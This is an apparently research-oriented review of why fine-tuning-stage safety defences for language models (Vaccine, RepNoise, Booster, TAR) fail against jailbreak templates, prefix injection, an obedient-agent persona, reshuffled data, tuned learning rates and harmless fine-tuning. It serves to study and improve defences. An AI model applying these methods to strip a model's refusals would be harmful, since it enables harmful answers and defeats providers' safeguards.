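With clean data, the scores are already between 66.1 and 77.9. A customer who uploaded only news articles would get back a model that gives harmful answers to about three-quarters of the requests, provided someone writes the opening of each answer. Harmful fine-tuning hardly matters for this template on this model. Adding 10% harmful data raises the score by 9.4 points after plain training and by 4.6 after Vaccine, and lowers it by 3.5 after RepNoise and by 10.2 after Booster.

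By contrast, in the Booster experiments, which used direct requests, all four safety-trained Llama2-7B models scored below 2 after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The task and laboratory were also different, but a gap of about 70 points is hard to explain by anything except the template.

The clean column also counts against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful abilities. If it had removed them from this model, the model could not have continued a pre-written opening with harmful content. Instead, its score of 77.9 was the highest in the column. However, RepNoise barely worked on Llama2-7B in any test, so this may not apply to models where it works.

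Two results in the table are harder to interpret. The model with no safety training has the lowest score on clean data, which may be because it had learned to answer everything with a news category, much like the one-word answers in the Vaccine experiments. Booster's score tends to fall as the share of harmful data rises, the opposite of what happens with direct requests. Jiang and Pan do not explain this trend, and it may be partly chance because each cell comes from a single run.

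### The missing comparison

A two-by-two experiment would separate the two causes. The harmful examples in the fine-tuning data would be either direct or in a template, and so would the test requests. Jiang and Pan report only two of the four combinations, because they always used the same form at both stages. The table shows their results for Llama2-7B with news topics and prefix injection, with a row added for clean data. Each cell gives the result for plain safety training first and Booster second.

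| Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data | Direct requests at test | Prefix injection at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 70.3 / 76.4 |
| Direct | 40.7 / 3.0 | not reported |
| In prefix injection | not reported | 79.7 / 66.2 |

If a developer fine-tuned a Booster model on direct harmful examples and then tested it with a template, a high score would mean that the template works as an ordinary jailbreak and that the attacker did not need to include it in the training data. Prefix injection on Llama2-7B would almost certainly produce a high score, since it already succeeds after clean fine-tuning.

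The bottom-left combination, in which a model is fine-tuned on wrapped examples and tested with direct requests, is just as informative. If the model complied, the template would have helped the attacker break its refusals in general. If it refused, it would have learned to comply only when the template is present, and a provider that tested it only with direct requests would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

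*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) made the full comparison on an undefended GPT-4 and found that answers were most harmful when the template appeared both in fine-tuning and at test time. It is unknown whether this also holds for a model with one of the three defences.

There is no clean-data score for role play or refusal suppression, but comparing results across the customer's tasks gives some indication of how much fine-tuning contributes to the damage. With prefix injection, plain training scored between 74.6 and 80.3 on Llama2-7B whichever task the customer chose. With refusal suppression, it scored about 72 on film reviews and news topics but only 35.4 on maths problems, and role play shows a similar drop. Models without safety training show no such drop, so the maths-trained models had evidently kept more of their refusals. The task should matter less if these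 two templates could defeat refusals unaided, as prefix injection can, so fine-tuning seems to play a larger part in the damage they cause.

### Evidence from chat models

Fine-tuning clearly matters on chat models. The harm score of the Qwen model with plain safety training rose from 41.4 after 20 passes to 74.3 after 100. The data and the prefix injection template were the same in both cases, so the extra harm came from the extra training.

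Jiang and Pan also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Prefix injection alone produced a harmful score of 15.0, which rose to 54.0 after fine-tuning on news topics with 10% harmful data.

A test on Llama2-7B-chat suggests the same conclusion. The model was running RobustKV, a jailbreak defence that discards words that receive little attention from the model.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
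|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful fine-tuning | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 57.7 | 64.5 | 31.7 | 62.5 |

Before fine-tuning, none of the templates worked on more than about one request in twenty. RobustKV probably accounts for part of this, so the templates might work more often on the model without it. None of the models in these before-and-after tests had Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster, and the comparisons do not separate the effect of the harmful examples from that of the harmless ones mixed in with them. Still, they show that prefix injection is much weaker when the model has to write the opening itself and already refuses well. On such models, a defence that prevented harmful learning could prevent a lot of damage.

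Rosati and colleagues measured how RepNoise affects jailbreaks when there is no fine-tuning at all. They gave 64 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for jailbreaks, to Llama2-7B-chat with and without RepNoise. They used four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Without RepNoise | With RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (a computer search for a string of characters that makes the model comply) | 11% | 5% |
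| Jailbreak prompts written by people | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-shot prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Direct requests | 0% | 0% |

The drop for GCG was from about seven successes to three in 64 requests, which Rosati and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). They conclude that RepNoise neither improves nor weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Two defences designed to resist jailbreaks cut GCG's success rate to 1% and 2% in the same test, although they made some of the other attacks more successful.

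The zeros are less informative than they look. The human-written jailbreak prompts most closely resemble the attack templates, but they failed completely on the chat model even without RepNoise, so the test could not show an improvement. With only 64 requests, a true success rate of 4% would produce no successes about 7% of the time. A better test would use templates that sometimes work on the undefended model and try them on the defended model both before and after fine-tuning on direct harmful examples.

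## Why does protection learned on direct requests not carry over?

The cause is unsettled. The simplest explanation is that Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster train only on direct requests, so nothing in their training controls how the model responds to a harmful request inside an attack template. Other possible explanations are that the model detects the harm in such a request but answers anyway, that its refusal depends on the first few words of its answer, or that the template weakens an internal signal that triggers refusal. These explanations overlap, and nearly all the evidence comes from models with none of the three defences.

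### Training on one form of request

Write ℓ(w; x) for whatever a defence tries to keep small on a harmful request x. In simplified form, the developer minimises an average over direct requests:

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ(w; x_i)

An attacker with a template T benefits if a different average is large:

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ(w; T(x_i))

Lowering the first average lowers the second only to the extent that the model treats T(x) like x.

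Vaccine's perturbations teach the model to refuse when its activations lie within a limited distance of those for a direct request, but a template could move the activations much further. Akram and colleagues call this region "exactly the neighborhood that a later harmful fine-tuning step would explore", but they do not measure whether it is. The original default perturbation budget of 2, split evenly over the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, allows each layer 2/√32, or about 0.35, spread over all the tokens in the text.

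The missing measurement is the distance a template moves the activations at each layer,

d_l(x) = ‖h_l(T(x)) − h_l(x)‖

compared with the size of Vaccine's perturbation at the same layer. Here h_l is the output of the layer's attention module at a matching position, such as the last token before the answer. If d_l were many times larger than the perturbation, Vaccine would never have trained the model anywhere near the templates. If it were smaller, distance could not explain the failure. The comparison would be cheap, but nobody seems to have published it.

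RepNoise trains a model's activations on harmful answers towards noise, but only when those answers follow direct questions. The activations also depend on the text before the answer, so the same answer after an attack template produces different activations, which RepNoise has not trained towards noise.

Booster flattens the harmful loss on direct requests, but the loss on requests in a template can stay steep. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its harmful loss is u²/2 on direct requests and (u² + v²)/2 on templated ones. Booster's penalty depends only on the direct loss, so it pushes u towards 0 and ignores v. At u = 0 and v = 2, the direct loss is flat, but an attacker who trains on the template can still take a step of length 0.1, which moves v to 1.9 and lowers the templated loss from 2 to 1.805. In a real model, both losses depend on the same weights, so flattening one probably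 flattens the other to some degree. Researchers could measure this by comparing the steepness of the harmful loss with and without a template in a Booster model.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) comes closest to testing this explanation directly. It evaluates representative alignment-stage defences on Llama-3-8B when the provider's harmful examples and the user's come from different distributions. The defences did substantially worse than the paper's own method, both at preventing harmful answers and at learning the user's task. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the provider's harmful data. That is plausible, but a mismatch between datasets is not the same as an unseen attack template, and the explanation also requires the same defences to do well when the two distributions match. If the defences do overfit, the developer cannot correct this later because, as Nguyen and colleagues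 point out in *Antibody*, this kind of safety training is static.

Training on direct requests can carry over to templates, at least before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained three chat models on harmless conversations and on refusals to 5,000 harmful requests, apparently without templates. They then tested the models on a fixed set of human-written jailbreak templates. The templates' success rate fell from 72.9% to 15.3% on Mistral-7B and from 26.2% to 9.9% on Gemma-7B, and stayed at about 7% on Llama-3-8B. Perhaps refusals carry over to templates at first, but harmful fine-tuning undoes them more easily there than on direct requests.

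Distance also doesn't explain prefix injection on Llama2-7B, where the compliant opening seems to be part of the answer. The model computes each token's activations only from that token and the text before it, so the opening, which comes after the request, cannot change the activations on the request. The unfamiliar part must be the answer so far. The model has learned to refuse at the start of an answer, but not after it has apparently begun to comply.

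### Does it help if the safety data resemble the attack?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals lasted longer when the safety data were less similar to the later fine-tuning data. This is the best available evidence, though weak, and it conflicts with the coverage argument, which implies that safety data more like the attacker's data would give better protection.

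They trained Llama-2 models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using different subsets of the BeaverTails questions. To choose the subsets, they ran the safety examples and the fine-tuning examples through a model without safety training and compared the final activations. One subset contained the safety examples most similar to the fine-tuning data, another contained the least similar, and a third was chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers with 5,000 safety examples and no further defence. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

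| | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| After Alpaca instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| After SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| **Llama-2-13B** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| After Alpaca instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| After SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
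| After 100 harmful examples | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |

After harmless fine-tuning, the least similar safety data gave the lowest score in all four rows. The differences on the 7B model are only three to five points, and the scores look like percentages of 300 requests, so each would have a standard error of nearly three points.

The table shows almost no effect for harmful fine-tuning. On the 7B model, the least similar data did slightly worse. On the 13B model, it did 4.3 points better, but it was already 6.3 points ahead before fine-tuning. The evidence for an effect is a little stronger with only 1,000 safety examples, where the gap on the 13B model grew from 5.3 points before fine-tuning to 11.7 after. Less similar data also did better on the 7B model when Hsiung and colleagues mixed safety examples into the harmful fine-tuning data (40.7 against 46.7).

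Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of data produces refusals that similar fine-tuning data can easily overwrite. This is compatible with the coverage argument, which concerns a different test. Hsiung and colleagues always tested with the same kind of harmful request and measured how well existing refusals survived fine-tuning. An unseen template also changes the test requests, and the model may not have refused those even before fine-tuning.

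If their explanation holds for templates, fine-tuning on wrapped requests might weaken refusals of direct requests less than fine-tuning on direct requests does. This is one of the combinations Jiang and Pan did not report.

A preliminary experiment in another version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* suggests a further way a template could make an attack stronger. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 similar, list-format examples from Alpaca raised its harmfulness from 0% to 56.3%, while training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose activations were closest to those of harmful data raised it to only 40.7%. Examples that resemble one another therefore seem to damage refusals more. Harmful requests in a template share its wording, which may have a similar effect. Comparing one template with a mixture of templates would be a simple test of this.

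### Recognising harm without refusing

Jiang and Pan initially suspected that the models failed because they could not distinguish wrapped harmful requests from harmless ones. To check, they made a t-SNE plot of a safety-trained model's activations, which usually places texts with similar activations close together. The harmful requests, including those in unseen templates, were separate from the harmless ones. Jiang and Pan concluded that the model can distinguish harmful requests but does not use that ability when it answers.

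They supported this with a classifier made from a language model and a single output layer. They trained it on direct harmful requests and ordinary Alpaca instructions, then tested it on harmful requests in all four forms. It missed between 0.1% and 8.1% of them, depending on the model and template. The highest figure is for Llama-3.2-3B, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether it is for role play or refusal suppression.

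These results don't show that the model recognises harm. The harmless texts in the plot are maths problems, film reviews and news items. A question about burglary differs from all of these in subject, length and format, so the two groups could separate even if the model had no concept of harm. The classifier's training data are more varied, but it could still pass if it had only learned what BeaverTails questions look like, because the templates keep those questions word for word. The false-alarm rate would reveal this, but Jiang and Pan measured it only for a related detector, on the same three harmless tasks.

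Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that such classifiers can fail on harmful requests from other datasets. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven chat models, using harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless instructions from Alpaca, much the same sources as Jiang and Pan used. The classifiers were at least 99% accurate on new examples from those sources, but they detected only 10.5% to 30.5% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 12.1% to 43.4% from AdvBench.

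Wang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Classifiers trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When they reworded those versions to change their structure, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Even a basic method that counts words and short phrases, without activations, scored 84% to 100% on the original task.

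The models may still have a concept of harm. A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples most easily, which may be phrasing even if the activations also contain information about harm. A fair test would put harmless and borderline questions in the same attack templates as the harmful ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" in the role play template should be classified as harmless, even though it contains a violent word and the attacker's wording.

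Experiments that change the activations provide better evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful and harmless instructions that models had either refused or accepted. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal without changing how the model appeared to represent harmfulness. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on that representation. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) likewise found that models represent the decision to answer and the safety of the request along nearly perpendicular directions.

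Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals have different effects by asking a model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is good evidence. The second is weaker because the refusal direction itself makes words such as "No" more likely, so the model could keep answering "No" even if its judgement had changed.

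Recognition also seems to survive some attacks better than others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during successful jailbreaks:

| Attack | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal in the request |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (a persona with no restrictions) | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | Suppressed | Present |
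| CodeAttack (the request is hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN closely resembles role play, so a reasonable explanation for that template is that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse. This would not explain attacks that disguise the request more thoroughly. Once the model began to answer, however, the harm signal returned strongly with DAN and PAIR and moderately with CodeAttack. Similarly, when *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, the activations there clearly indicated harm, and did so more strongly later in the answer.

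Chua and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks, and Zhao and colleagues did not test Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster. The RepNoise probes provide limited evidence about a defended model. They identified harmful text almost as well in that model as in the original, but they used direct requests and may have relied on phrasing. Even if the defended models do detect harm in a template, researchers would still have to explain why they do not refuse.

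### Refusal in the first few words

One possible reason is that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained models with the pre-trained models they came from. On harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

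A language model gives an answer y the probability

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × P(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probabilities of its first few tokens. Suppose it lowers the probability of a compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens that follow that opening. The complete harmful answer is then 500 times less likely. But if an attacker writes the opening, the model is as likely to continue with the harmful answer as it was before safety training.

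Qi and colleagues tested how the first few tokens of an answer affect the rest of it. A pre-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they gave safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this weakness to a lack of training examples that start to comply and then refuse. People rarely write such examples, and a model that already opens with a refusal seldom produces them during reinforcement learning.

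The same pattern appears during harmful fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest at the start of the answer. After six training steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. If refusal depends on a few tokens, an attacker can remove it by changing the model's predictions for just those tokens.

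This explains prefix injection on Llama2-7B well, including why it works after fine-tuning on clean data. Vaccine perturbs the model's activations during training but trains only on complete refusals, so the model never learns to stop after a compliant opening. The failures of RepNoise and Booster are harder to explain, because both train on whole compliant answers, which should in principle extend their protection to later tokens. But Booster's penalty does not make harmful continuations improbable, and RepNoise barely worked on this model even against direct requests.

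Refusal suppression also fits, since it forbids the words that usually begin a refusal. Role play fits less well because it does not dictate how the response begins, although answering as a character might lead the model away from its usual refusal phrases.

Later work supports the link between depth and resistance to pre-written openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The staged method suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, and the models trained with it resisted pre-written openings better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, rather than spreading the decision through the answer. Overwriting that decision could make the replies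 either safer or less safe, which suggests that it remains a single weak point for an attacker who can write it.

Two papers also propose reasons why refusal is concentrated at the start of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond pre-written openings. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that safety training concentrates its gradients on early tokens and leaves later ones undertrained. It adds that methods such as Vaccine constrain fine-tuning without fixing this. This misdescribes Vaccine, which acts before fine-tuning, but the broader criticism may still be right.

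Nobody appears to have measured how far refusal extends beyond the first few tokens in Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster models. Researchers could repeat the comparison by Qi and colleagues on each one, supplying one, five or ten tokens of a harmful answer and recording how often the model returns to refusing. Running the test before and after harmful fine-tuning would show whether the defences preserve refusal beyond the opening words.

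### Suppressing the refusal feature

Templates may also work by weakening an internal signal that leads to refusal. Yu and colleagues measured this signal, the refusal feature, by averaging a model's activations over 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and subtracting:

r_l = mean h_l(harmful) − mean h_l(harmless)

They took the activations at the last token of the user's turn in each layer. They collected jailbreaks that had succeeded against three chat models and calculated how each type of attack moved the activations. All four types, including the human-written templates, moved them against the refusal feature much more than would be expected by chance.

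To test whether this caused the jailbreaks, they restored the feature while the model was answering:

h′ = h − r̂ r̂ᵀh + r̄

Here r̂ is the refusal feature scaled to length 1. The middle term removes the part of the activations along r̂, and r̄ replaces it with its average value for the same harmful requests without an attack. The attack's other changes to the activations remain. This stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, which is much stronger evidence than the similarity in direction alone.

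It is less clear what the refusal feature represents. Yu and colleagues calculate it from harmful and harmless requests and describe it as a predictor of harmfulness, so in their account an attack makes a request look harmless to the model. Jiang and Pan believe the request still looks harmful but the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues would separate harmfulness from refusal, and Yu and colleagues' feature may combine the two. The measurements also conflict. Yu and colleagues found that PAIR pushes activations against the refusal feature, whereas Chua and colleagues found that PAIR suppresses the harm signal and leaves the refusal signal active.

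Yu and colleagues used the finding to build ReFAT, which removes the refusal feature during part of the safety training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. This helped greatly against some attacks. On Gemma-7B, GCG's success rate was 11.6% with ReFAT and 54.7% with ordinary refusal training. The benefit was smaller for human-written templates:

| Success rate of human-written templates (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
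|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.1 | 72.9 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 7.2 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| ReFAT | 5.5 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

Only Mistral-7B clearly gained from ReFAT over ordinary refusal training. Protecting the refusal feature may therefore matter less for templates than the restoration experiment suggests, or ordinary training may already have stopped most of the templates that depend on that feature. ReFAT also failed against some GCG prompts that made the model answer in Italian or slang. The feature was calculated mainly from ordinary English requests, so ReFAT also seems to have a coverage problem.

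The refusal feature might explain why Vaccine sometimes helps against role play. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the feature approximates the kind of worst-case perturbation that Vaccine trains against. If so, Vaccine may already train the model to refuse when the feature is weak. But their evidence is limited because they compared the feature with 99 random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, removing almost any direction connected with refusal would do more damage than removing a random one. Comparing the feature with Vaccine's actual perturbations would be a better test.

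Yu and colleagues did no harmful fine-tuning after their safety training, so their results concern only ordinary jailbreaks. Asif and Amiri's work suggests that harmful fine-tuning also weakens activations along refusal directions, so a template and fine-tuning might both reduce the same signal. Restoring that signal in a Booster model after a template attack would test this. If the model refused again, the defence would have left the rest of the refusal mechanism intact. If it still complied, the fine-tuning would have damaged something else, perhaps the connection between the signal and the words of the refusal.

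## Do the defences also fail when the attack changes in other ways?

Yes, and some of these changes are smaller than adding a template. RepNoise has failed when attackers used harmful questions from another dataset, raised the learning rate or just reordered the same examples. Vaccine and Booster have faced fewer such tests, but neither worked well when an attacker trained for longer. Booster's refusals may also be less secure than they look when the model samples its words partly at random, as most chatbots do. Failure on unseen templates therefore seems to be one case of a wider weakness, though an unusually easy one to exploit.

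### Harmful questions from another dataset

The RepNoise paper includes the test that comes closest to a change of template. The defence was built from BeaverTails as usual, then attacked with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories. These resemble the BeaverTails questions but come from a different source, have different formatting and cover some new topics, such as malware. Fine-tuning on 100 of them, in about 50 training steps, raised average harmfulness to 0.74, as high as an undefended model reaches under the strongest attacks. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples gave 0.06. Only the data differed, so RepNoise seems to protect against BeaverTails more than against harmful requests in general.

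HEx-PHI contains only questions, so the developers generated compliant answers with a Llama2-7B-chat model that had been successfully attacked using BeaverTails. Its answers probably resemble BeaverTails answers in style. If so, mainly the questions were new. An attack template also changes the text before the answer, so RepNoise's failures on templates are less surprising.

The developers then extended the defence with the other 230 HEx-PHI questions, and harmfulness after the attack fell to 0.01. A developer who knows the attacker's dataset can apparently close the gap. But the extra training used 15 times the usual learning rate, and the paper does not report whether the model could still write fluently afterwards. Some of the paper's other very low scores came from models that could no longer write fluently.

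A larger change in the data gave similar results. The developers built one defence from BeaverTails and another from toxic text, where the harmful task is to continue an offensive passage. They then attacked each defence with both kinds of data. The table shows harmfulness (or toxicity, for attacks with toxic text) at three learning rates.

| Defence built from | Attack data | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
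|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| No defence | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The BeaverTails defence did almost nothing against the two stronger toxic-text attacks, and it made the weakest one more effective. The toxic-text defence worked better against BeaverTails attacks, stopping the weakest and weakening the next. RepNoise's developers do not regard this as a major limitation, because neural networks generally do worse on unfamiliar data. They advise users to collect examples from every domain they want to block. This is feasible for subjects, which a developer can list, but covering the different ways an attack can be worded is much harder.

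### Higher learning rates

In the main RepNoise experiments, the attacker's learning rate never exceeded 8 × 10⁻⁵. An appendix covers a wider range:

| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | garbled |
| RepNoise | garbled | 0.04 | garbled | 0.08 | 0.08 | garbled |

"Garbled" marks models that no longer wrote fluent text, and the classifier gave their output a harmfulness score of 0.00. RepNoise resisted the attacks at every learning rate in the table, partly because three of the attacks left the model unable to write fluently. But when its developers trained the model on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, less than four times the highest rate in the main experiments, harmfulness reached 0.74.

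The attacker therefore has to find a learning rate high enough to beat the defence but low enough to leave a working model. The upper limit is unclear, because the paper reports garbled text at 5 × 10⁻⁴ in one place and puts the limit above 8 × 10⁻⁴ in another. Someone who has downloaded the weights can find such a rate by trying a few values, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot if the provider sets the learning rate.

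### The same examples in a different order

Even an attacker who copied the original settings exactly could have beaten RepNoise by trying a few times. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the RepNoise developers' attacks on their released model, using the same code, data and settings. The original program always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they used that order.

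They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama2-7B-chat. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but they showed only one possible outcome.

A developer can choose the random seed used to build RepNoise, but not the order of the attacker's data. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

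1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. An average over several runs can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is against an attacker who can retry.

TAR, which trains against simulated attacks of up to 64 steps, had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks from its paper on a model trained to withhold knowledge useful for biological weapons. Guessing on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge gives 25% accuracy. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five shuffles of the data, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model.

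Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem in a revised version of the TAR paper and traced it to a fault in a Hugging Face data-loading tool, which had replaced their random seeds with a default. As a result, every data ordering in their test attacks had also appeared in the simulated attacks used to train TAR. Some of TAR's apparent resistance to new attacks may therefore have depended on the examples arriving in a familiar order.

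TAR's developers concede that its resistance varies at 1,000 training steps, the length of attack Qi and colleagues used, but report that it is consistent up to 500 steps. The two sets of results are compatible. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier claim that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the TAR paper's revised abstract claims only "hundreds of steps".

### Different training code and settings

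Qi and colleagues also replaced RepNoise's attack program with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. A flaw in the original program may explain some of this. It computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that brings short texts up to a common length), so part of each update trained the model to predict filler. The new program computed the loss only on the answer.

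Qi and colleagues state that only the trainer differed, but their appendix describes a second difference. When producing test answers, the original code always chose the model's most likely next word, while their own code chose words partly at random. Random choice can itself produce more harmful answers, so the trainer may not explain the whole difference in results.

Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the RepNoise test examples appeared in the data used to train the defence and carry out the attack, although the RepNoise paper describes its test samples as unseen. This overlap could make the defence look better if it had learned the test questions, or make the attack look stronger if the attacker had. Qi and colleagues kept the overlapping data in their main tests so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

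A small change to the learning-rate schedule was enough to make an attack on TAR reliable. The original attack raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps, a common technique called warm-up, and then held it constant. This version sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently.

Qi and colleagues chose a longer warm-up after looking at how the original attacks failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss rose sharply, probably because large early updates damaged the model. The longer warm-up kept those updates small, and the loss fell smoothly. They suspect that TAR works largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. If so, it is much less effective against attackers who choose their training settings carefully.

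LoRA also largely defeated TAR, as TAR's developers had reported. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the original paper, so it hardly affected the average. For example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. The defence would look strong, even though an attacker needs only one method that works.

Booster also trains against a simulated attack, one much shorter than TAR's. Nobody appears to have tested it with the same series of reruns. Booster is very sensitive to its own settings, which gives no reason to expect it to be less sensitive to the attacker's settings.

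### Harmless fine-tuning data

An attacker may not need harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on either of two sets of 100 harmless examples, with 25 passes through each. One set contained the Alpaca instructions whose activations most resembled those of harmful data. In the other, the model played an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" that began its answers by agreeing to the request. In tests on three sets of harmful questions, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer them.

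The second attack is very close to an unseen template. When Qi and colleagues tested the model, they put the harmful questions inside the same obedient-agent wording that surrounded the training examples. The attack resembles Jiang and Pan's role-play attack with the harmful content removed from the fine-tuning data. A provider that screened this upload would find only harmless requests, although the persona might look suspicious. The wording may also elicit some of the harmful answers without any fine-tuning, as prefix injection does on Llama2-7B.

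RepNoise's developers had tried similar attacks and describe the defence as successful against them, but their figures are not very reassuring. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (completely harmful):

| | No defence, before → after | RepNoise, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of an obedient agent | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| 52,002 Alpaca instructions | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

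RepNoise reduced the damage in the first test, but the defended model still scored 3.4, which is past the middle of the scale. In the second test, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one. These runs used different loss weights from the released RepNoise model, so the released model's results may not match these exactly.

Qi and colleagues argue that this kind of recovery also undermines the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information. A hundred harmless examples cannot teach a model how to do harmful things, so the knowledge must have survived the defence. This is stronger evidence than the linear probe results in the RepNoise paper.

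They found the same with TAR. Fine-tuning the model on text whose content TAR was meant to preserve, and which should not contain the dangerous knowledge, restored much of its accuracy on the biological questions. But when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy on those questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Their learning rate was a tenth of that in the other experiment, so it is unclear whether the subject or the lower learning rate explains the smaller rise.

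### The format of the test question

The first released TAR model showed a weakness when the prompt format changed, even without fine-tuning. The standard test presents a plain multiple-choice question and checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. TAR scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would score. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format, which adds markers showing where the user's message begins and ends. The model then tended to reply in sentences, so GPT-4o or human readers identified its choice. Accuracy rose above 45% in this format.

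As in Jiang and Pan's result, a safeguard that looked sound with one form of prompt was much weaker with another. Chat formatting is not an attack template, though, since it contains nothing designed to persuade the model to comply. The experiment also switched from comparing letters to reading whole answers, which may account for some of the increase.

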